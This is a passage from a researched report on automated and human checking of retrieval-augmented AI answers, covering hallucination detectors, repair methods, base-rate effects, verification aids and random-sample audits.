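Entailment models are usually small programs trained on pairs of texts to judge whether one follows from the other. One widely used example, MiniCheck, has a version with fewer than a billion parameters. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs MiniCheck on its own computers so that questions and answers don't have to be sent to an outside model. The paper reports a test of MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth answers, measured by AUC, the chance that a checker rates a random unsupported item as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck scored 95.0% on question answering but only 70.8% and 72.3% on the other two tasks, so a good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

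General language models can do the same job when prompted as judges. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller model trained for the task. On the paper's own collection of answers, the prompted model had an F1 of 69.4% and the trained one 66.3%, but on RAGTruth's questions the trained model led by 67.1% to 61.7%. The trained model reached 99.6% on a set of errors that another model had been told to invent, so tests with artificial errors can make a checker look far better than it is.

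Both kinds of checker did worse on long sources. For sources longer than 5,000 characters, a page or two of text, the judge's F1 fell from 72.2% to 62.1% and the trained model's from 70.2% to 50.4%. Splitting documents into passages may therefore help the checker as well as the search.

A judge model can also state its confidence. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told models that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue both sides before deciding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 8.9% to 3.8%. Stated confidence matters more now that fewer vendors reveal a model's word probabilities. Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

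A narrower approach matches names, numbers and noun phrases. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score each one for similar wording, similar meaning and matching numbers. With N(s) for the numbers in the answer's phrase and N(e) for those in the best matching source text, the last score is

numbers in both N(s) and N(e) / numbers in either

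For the claim "16 weeks", the score is 1 if the only number in the source text is 16, and 0 if the only number is 12. If the text contains both 16 and the year 2025, the score falls to 1/2, although the claim is just as well supported.

Words can also match by accident, so the method repeats the scoring after removing either the strongest piece of evidence or the punctuation and symbols. A match that survives these changes counts for more. This stability test contributed more to accuracy than any other component. But it could penalise a fact that the handbook states only once, since removing that sentence removes all the support.

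Jia and colleagues used the scores to train a language model to do the checking. On RAGTruth, the best version had an AUC of 87.9% and an F1 of 76.9%, compared with 84.6% and 73.5% for the strongest competing method. Matching is weaker on relations between facts. For example, "Staff need 16 weeks' notice" and "Staff get 16 weeks' leave" share a number but make different claims.

The remaining approach needs no training. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a language model calculate the probability of a finished sentence with and without the retrieved text. For a sentence of n tokens, with z for the passages, the difference is

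gap = (1/n) × sum over i of [log p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

In an invented example, a model gives the token "16" a probability of 0.90 with the handbook and 0.05 without it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2.9, so the model's prediction of "16" depends heavily on the handbook. The model gives "full" a probability of 0.40 with the handbook and 0.30 without it. These logarithms differ by only 0.3, which is a reason to suspect that the handbook doesn't support the word.

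Bouke compared this method with others on the same sentences from three collections. The table shows the AUC for each.

| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 74.5% | 70.0% | 60.3% |
| Basic entailment model | 72.1% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| MiniCheck | 83.1% | 78.8% | 64.7% |
| Language model as judge | 85.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |

The gap works worst on short factual answers because the model may have already learned the answer. Removing the source then changes little, as with ContextCite. This should be less of a problem with a private handbook.

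The paper emphasises how little computing the method needs. With a small scoring model, the method used about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing and still reached 71.7% on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and needed only about 1.7 times as much computing as this small-model version. The gap's main advantage is that it requires neither labelled examples nor a trained checker. The scoring model can also differ from the model that wrote the answer, so an operator can check answers from a commercial model whose probabilities are unavailable.

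The same method can remove one chunk of the source at a time to suggest which passage a sentence relied on. People checked 120 supported sentences and found that the suggested passage fully or partly supported 82.5% of them.

### Checking parts of the source, then the whole

Yu and colleagues' hierarchical method, described earlier, compares each claim with short sections of the source and then with the full text. They tested it on 408 RAGTruth answers with more complete labels, using GPT-4o mini for every step.

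| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical checking | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
| One prompt to the same model | 86.1% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 100.0% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| LettuceDetect, a trained detector | 92.1% | 23.3% | 37.1% |

The paper reports an 83% improvement over the strongest competing method, HHEM, a gap of 35 points. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini achieves 30 of those points, so most of the gain comes from using a language model as the judge. The hierarchy helps more with locating errors, where its F1 for identifying the exact words was 40.4%, compared with 8.1% for the single prompt.

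The method costs about one US cent per answer. It sometimes misses changes in certainty, such as "may qualify" becoming "qualifies", and it raises false alarms when sources are repetitive or contradict each other.

### When unsupported statements are rare

The fewer unsupported statements a system makes, the larger the share of a checker's flags that are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are unsupported, and that a checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 40 unsupported statements and about 48 supported ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

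| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 88 flagged statements are unsupported. The checker is still useful, because a reviewer can find 40 of the 50 unsupported statements by reading 88 statements instead of 1,000. About 1.1% of the statements without a flag are unsupported, compared with 5% of all statements.

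The same checker's flags would be right 87% of the time if 300 of the 1,000 statements were unsupported, but 14% of the time if only 10 were. The old models in RAGTruth made many errors, so a checker with 80% precision there will probably have much lower precision on a good current system.

On RAGTruth claims, 17% of which were unsupported, Mulakkayala and colleagues' claim checker caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims but also flagged 27% of the others, so only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. If only 5% of all claims were unsupported, the same rates would reduce that share to about 14%. Changing the threshold helped little. When the checker flagged only claims that scored below 0.10, 46.4% of the flagged claims were unsupported, but it caught only 78.9% of the unsupported claims. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed.

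### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues tried three repairs on the 916 answers that their detector had flagged. The answers contained 7,926 claims, and the claim checker sent 3,014 of them for repair:

- Deletion removed every one of these claims.
- Replacement substituted the source text with the most words in common, or deleted the claim if that text failed another check.
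- Rewriting had a language model correct the claim. If the new version failed the check, the system tried replacement and then deletion.

The check rejected any new text with a number, date or name that was not in the source, and scored the edited text for support again. Only 913 of the 3,014 claims got an accepted rewrite.

| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
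| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers still judged to have unsupported content: Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| The same: Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| The same: Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked deletion as the most effective repair and rewriting as the least effective, but their estimates of the size of the effect varied widely. Qwen's scores showed the largest improvement, but the same Qwen model had also selected the claims to repair, so its evaluation was not fully independent.

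Part of the improvement comes from shortening the answers. If errors were independent, deleting 38% of the claims at random would have lowered Qwen's figure from 93.6% to about 82%. The further drop to 54.4% came from choosing which claims to delete, at least by Qwen's standard.

Examples from the study show what each repair loses. Deletion removed all three of these claims completely.

| Original claim | What the source contains | Replacement | Rewriting |
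|---|---|---|---|
| A woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison | The 15 years, but not the date | Keeps the 15 years | Keeps the 15 years |
| A restaurant is "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" | A complaint about the menu | Inserts the complaint about the menu | "The ambiance is classy and casual." |
| The user should scroll to the "Default browser" section | The name "Web browser" | Copies the whole step from the source | Corrects the name |

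In the restaurant example, replacement produced a supported sentence on the wrong subject, which the study still counted as retained content.

Repair also changed answers that may have been fine. Human annotators had marked no hallucination in 176 of the 916 answers, but the system edited 83.5% of those 176. Deletion removed about a quarter of their text. The judges had found unsupported content in most of these answers before the repair, so some of the edits may have fixed errors that the annotators missed. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete or useful. The detector did not flag 203 bad answers, so they were not repaired.

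Another option is to generate two answers and choose the better one. Niu and colleagues tried this with answers from two weak models. Choosing the answer with fewer flagged passages lowered the share of answers containing hallucinations from 52.4% to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no flags lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 tasks without an answer. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the stricter rule lowered the share from 9.8% to 4.8% and left only two tasks unanswered. This approach avoids awkward edits, but the operator has to pay for a second answer.

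### Errors that the writer and checker share

A checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. An operator would therefore do better to use a checker from a different developer.

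Support checkers from different vendors may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised judging models and general language models from different vendors made many of the same errors. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of research tasks and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average. Neither study tested support checkers in restricted systems, so an operator would need to measure the overlap on its own answers.

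In the example with 1,000 statements, the checker missed 10 unsupported ones. A second checker with the same accuracy would catch 8 of those 10 if its errors were independent of the first checker's, and none if it made exactly the same mistakes. With independent errors, however, flagging every statement that either checker flags would raise the number of false alarms from about 48 to about 93.

### Wrong sources and missing conditions

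Even a perfect support checker would approve "12 weeks" if the system had retrieved only the old memo. A checker that searched the whole source set might detect the conflict with the handbook, but it would still need a way to determine which document is in force. Comparing the answer with the documents cannot reveal a mistake that they all contain.

A checker that tests each claim in an answer can't detect omissions, because it tests only what the answer says. GOV.UK Chat's answer about rental income would pass, although it left out the new reporting rules. A judge can look for omissions directly, but they are hard to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and asked language models to find them. The models found every contradiction and 95.6% of the hallucinations, but only 28.4% of the omissions.

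The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In a separate comparison, a general prompt caught 31% of omissions, while one that listed the types of error caught 79%. Both wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

No prompt can make up for text that the checker never receives. If the source was split badly and the passage lost the condition requiring a year's service, the checker will approve "16 weeks" even for a new recruit.

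## What helps a person check an answer?

People catch more wrong answers when they read the source text than when they rely on another model's explanation of why an answer is right. A link to the exact passage can also save them time, but in everyday use people rarely open a source. Marks that show how confident a system is have had only small effects on what people think of an answer.

### The steps of a check

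To check an answer about parental leave fully, an employee would have to:

1. Open the cited source.
2. Find the passage that supports each claim.
3. Compare the answer's scope and conditions with those in the passage.
4. Confirm that the document is current and applies to them.
5. Look for anything important that the answer left out.

| Reply | Problem | Step that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| "16 weeks", citing a page that does not exist | The citation is invented | 1 |
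| "16 weeks on full pay", citing the handbook | No passage mentions full pay | 2 |
| "All staff get 16 weeks", citing the handbook | The passage requires a year's service | 3 |
| "12 weeks", citing the old memo | The handbook has replaced the memo | 4 |
| "16 weeks", citing the handbook | Another page sets a deadline for applying | 5 |

The first three steps need only the cited page. An employee who followed them carefully would still accept "12 weeks", because the memo exists and supports the figure. The fourth step may need information from elsewhere, such as whether a newer policy has replaced the document. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) graded chatbots' sources on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, which form a common checklist. The memo would do well on relevance, authority and purpose, so its date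 is the best clue that something is wrong.

The fifth step is the hardest because no citation points to missing text. The employee can read the pages around the passage or ask the assistant a follow-up question such as "Who does not qualify?" When GOV.UK Chat left out the reporting rules for landlords, the consumer group Which? got them by asking a direct follow-up question.

Asking a second AI tool does not replace these steps, because two assistants that both retrieve the memo would agree on 12 weeks. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check data-driven articles, a few participants compared one AI tool with another without consulting the original data.

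### How often do people open a source?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with cited sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of Asta, a research assistant with separate tools for finding scholarly papers and answering questions from them. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots.

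In a fourth study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would rely on an AI system's verdicts about eight claims. Participants could open two source documents for each claim without leaving the page. The table also includes the earlier experiment with the fictional assistant Theta.

| Setting | How often people opened a source |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews, March 2025 | About 1% of visits |
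| Asta's question-answering tool, February to August 2025 | About 4% to 6% of reports |
| Nine chatbots, published 2026 | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
| Theta, August 2024 | About 26% of replies with links |
| Documents on the same page, published 2026 | 64% of people opened both documents for every claim |

These rates measure different things. The first is probably a little too low because Chapekis and colleagues could match clicks to at most three sources per summary. The Asta figure counts visits to a cited paper's own page. Clicking a citation in Asta first opens a card with an excerpt, which may be all a user needs. Use of these cards rose by 27% between users' first and fourth questions.

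People who open a paper after reading an answer aren't always checking the answer. Users of Asta's question-answering tool opened a paper after 5.5% of the reports that a language model had graded as high quality and 3.8% of those it had graded as low quality. If people opened papers mainly because they doubted an answer, they should have done so more often after the low-quality reports.

The rate in the last row is high partly because participants had to judge each verdict and had up to five minutes to do it. But people in the Theta experiment also had a task to complete and opened far fewer sources, so putting the documents on the same page probably helped. Explanations written by a model made participants less likely to open all the documents. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one.

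### Links, quotations and highlighting

Each aid does part of the check for the reader and leaves the rest.

| Aid | What it does | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a whole document | Opens the source | Find the passage and do all the later steps |
| Link to the exact passage | Finds the passage | Compare it with the answer, check the date and look for omissions |
| Highlighted text | Shows which words in the answer and source correspond | The same |
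| Verbatim quotation | Puts the source's wording beside the answer | Read the surrounding text for conditions, then do the later steps |
| Retrieved passages beside the answer | Show several texts that may be relevant | Decide which one applies and whether it supports the answer |
| A second model's verdict | Proposes a judgement | Check the verdict against the source |
| Confidence or factuality mark | Suggests which answers need attention | The whole check |

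Links to exact passages had the largest effect in *Traceable Text* (2024), a small study of medical notes. Participants read an AI summary next to the original note and answered questions about it. In half the tasks, they could click a phrase in the summary to find the matching phrase in the note. The first four summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, and the questions required participants to notice where the summary and note disagreed.

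With the links, participants answered 28 of 40 of these questions correctly (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without them. They also took less time, 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Only 20 people took part, each answering two questions with the links and two without. The true effect could be smaller, and the questions were deliberately tricky, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. When experts had already corrected the summaries, participants scored 90% with the links and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

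Participants' confidence in their answers did not differ detectably between the two versions, although their accuracy did. Asking people how sure they feel is therefore a poor way to evaluate a checking aid. A link to the wrong passage could also make a false claim look supported.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a similar aid for a chatbot that analyses data. Participants could click a claim, such as the share of customers who checked out, to see the analysis behind it. When the chatbot sometimes made mistakes, participants rated wrong claims with these links as less accurate than wrong claims with computer code or no explanation. When it made no mistakes, they tended to rate claims with links as more accurate than claims with no explanation. The links seem to have helped participants judge both wrong and correct claims.

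### Retrieved passages compared with a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three aids in an experiment in which 162 people marked AI answers as correct or incorrect. The answers covered five details, such as the location or main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had created these by asking a model for plausible but incorrect answers.

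The participants were divided at random into three groups of 54. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
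| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the others. With A for the share of answers accepted, J for the share of judgements that were right and w for the share of answers that were wrong,

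share of wrong answers caught = ½ × (1 + (J − A) / w)

For the passages, this gives ½ × (1 + (0.831 − 0.647) / 0.3), or 81%.

The main result is that participants given explanations caught about half as many errors as the others and felt just as sure of themselves. The three groups still did not differ significantly in their share of right judgements, because the group with explanations accepted nearly all the right answers along with most of the wrong ones. Participants given passages were faster than those given the whole article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers.

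The whole article may still be better for complicated answers. On lists and summaries, people with the article judged answers significantly more accurately than people with the explanation. They also did better than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on.

The experiment does not show that every model's verdict is harmful. Irons and colleagues had prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", although it sometimes pointed out the error anyway. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model prompted for an impartial judgement might have misled them less. This group also could not open the article, which may explain some of the harm.

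Two other experiments gave people both a verdict and access to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, participants accepted 36% of wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 32% when they saw one kind of explanation, and 39% when they saw another. These differences were not significant, so an explanation may do little harm when the sources are one click away. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that a verdict could mislead people even when they had the evidence.

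In that Google DeepMind study, reviewers judged whether sentences from the Gemini model were accurate, including 280 sentences about which an AI assistant was unsure. On those 280, reviewers who saw the assistant's search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the assistant's own verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for reviewers without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help, with no detectable difference between them. Reviewers who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict judged 86% correctly when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong.

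*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, mostly when the predictions were wrong, and did not make people's decisions more accurate. A support checker in a restricted system would therefore be safer if it showed the reader the passage it compared with the claim as well as its verdict.

### Confidence and factuality marks

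A confidence mark gives the reader no source text. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested several versions of such marks on 5,151 American adults in *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026). Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. By design, half of the answers were wrong. One gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily when the right dose was 100 mg.

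Some screenshots had no mark. The others showed a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before they learned whether it was right.

| | Average perceived accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.78 |
| Wrong answers | 3.63 |
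| Answers marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence mark changed people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Its effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence mark made even a wrong dose look more accurate. Such marks can help only if the system's confidence is usually justified.

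No type of mark led to significantly higher accuracy ratings than another after correction for multiple comparisons. High or low labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, by about a seventh of a standard deviation, but this effect disappeared when participants learned whether the answer was right.

Participants in this experiment could not open a source and did not have to act on an answer, so the experiment does not show whether marks help people catch errors. The researchers cite another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

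Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that people interpret confidence percentages differently. Some took the percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. If a leave assistant displayed "85%", the employee would need to know which of these it meant. One interviewee assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, and saw no need to do so herself. Several preferred an excerpt from the source because it would take less effort to check.

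### When is a check worth the time?

If checking an answer takes as long as finding it without help, the assistant saves nothing. With R for the time the research would take without the assistant, a for the time needed to ask and read the answer, and k for the time needed to check it,

time saved = R − (a + k)

An employee might need 15 minutes to find the leave policy without the system. If the system answers in one minute and the employee spends 14 minutes checking the answer, the employee saves no time. If a link to the exact passage cuts the check to five minutes, the employee saves nine minutes. An answer that saves no time may still be useful, for example by suggesting the right term to search for.

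People under time pressure tend to skip the check. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for tracing claims to research papers. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, which was too little time to verify claims against the documents. One said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". An employer who expects the full time savings from an assistant may therefore leave staff too little time to check its answers.

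Checking every claim equally carefully makes little sense. A check is worth its cost when

(chance the claim is wrong) × (chance the check reveals it) × (cost of the error) > cost of the check

If a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check would catch 80% of such errors, the check has a 4% chance of catching an error. When wrongly expecting full pay would cost an employee £2,000, the check is worth £80 on average, far more than the cost of ten minutes' work. For a question about when the canteen closes, where a mistake would cost £2, the check is worth 8p.

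The employee should first check the claim they are about to act on, especially if they cannot undo the action. They should pay attention to amounts, deadlines and conditions, and to any statement that they don't need to do something. It would be reasonable to follow all five steps and call the personnel department before a decision about months of income. For a question about the canteen, reading the quoted sentence is enough.

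In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, part of the October 2026 study, 39% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check answers. Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always verified answers, and 39 respondents said they never did.

An organisation can also use a program's confidence to decide which answers people review. Jain and colleagues used an AI to rate 1,918 sentences, then gave people the 280 it rated with the lowest confidence. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Replacing its ratings of those 280 sentences with the majority view of several unaided reviewers raised this to 89.3%, and giving the reviewers quotations and search results raised it to 91.3%.

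The reviewers saw 15% of the sentences, but these contained almost half of the AI's mistakes. The rest, about 125 mistakes, were in sentences that nobody reviewed because the AI was confident about them. A person should therefore check even the confident answers for claims with serious consequences.

### Checking a random sample

A user can check one answer, but an organisation can estimate how often its system is wrong for everyone. If a share p of all answers is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen answers contain no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

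p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If 300 random answers contain no errors, the organisation can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. With only 30 error-free answers, the rate could still be nearly 10%. The upper limit for 300 answers rises to about 1.6% if one is wrong and 2.6% if three are.

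At ten minutes per answer, an audit of 300 answers takes 50 hours. Users of GOV.UK Chat asked 15,000 questions in its first weeks, and spending ten minutes checking each answer would have taken them 2,500 hours. But users can't learn from an audit whether the particular answer they received is right. At an error rate of 1%, 150 of those 15,000 answers would be wrong.

The limit also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the limit rises to about 3 / (n × d). With the detection rates from the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the limit after 300 answers with no errors found would be 1.2% if auditors worked from retrieved passages and 2.5% if they worked from a model's explanations. Auditors also need access to the whole source set, or they will miss outdated documents and omissions.

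Using several auditors helps. In the Google DeepMind study, individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority view of several reviewers was right 80.6% of the time. Practice also raised individual accuracy, to 82.7% in a later round. By then, the quotations no longer improved reviewers' accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. An organisation could have its auditors record their own judgement before they see a checker's.

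The sample has to come from the questions people actually ask, and it should include refusals. A good overall result can still hide poor results on one subject. If 5% of questions concern pay, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 rules out only error rates above 18% for pay questions. An organisation most worried about pay should draw a separate sample of those questions.

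An audit covers only the system that produced the answers. If the supplier replaces the model, or the operator changes the instructions or search settings, the organisation needs a new random sample. If documents change too often for a full audit each time, staff can find new faults quickly by repeating the questions that depend on an edited page. However, once developers have adjusted the system until it passes those questions, a result with no errors no longer supports the 3/n limit, and the organisation has to draw new ones.
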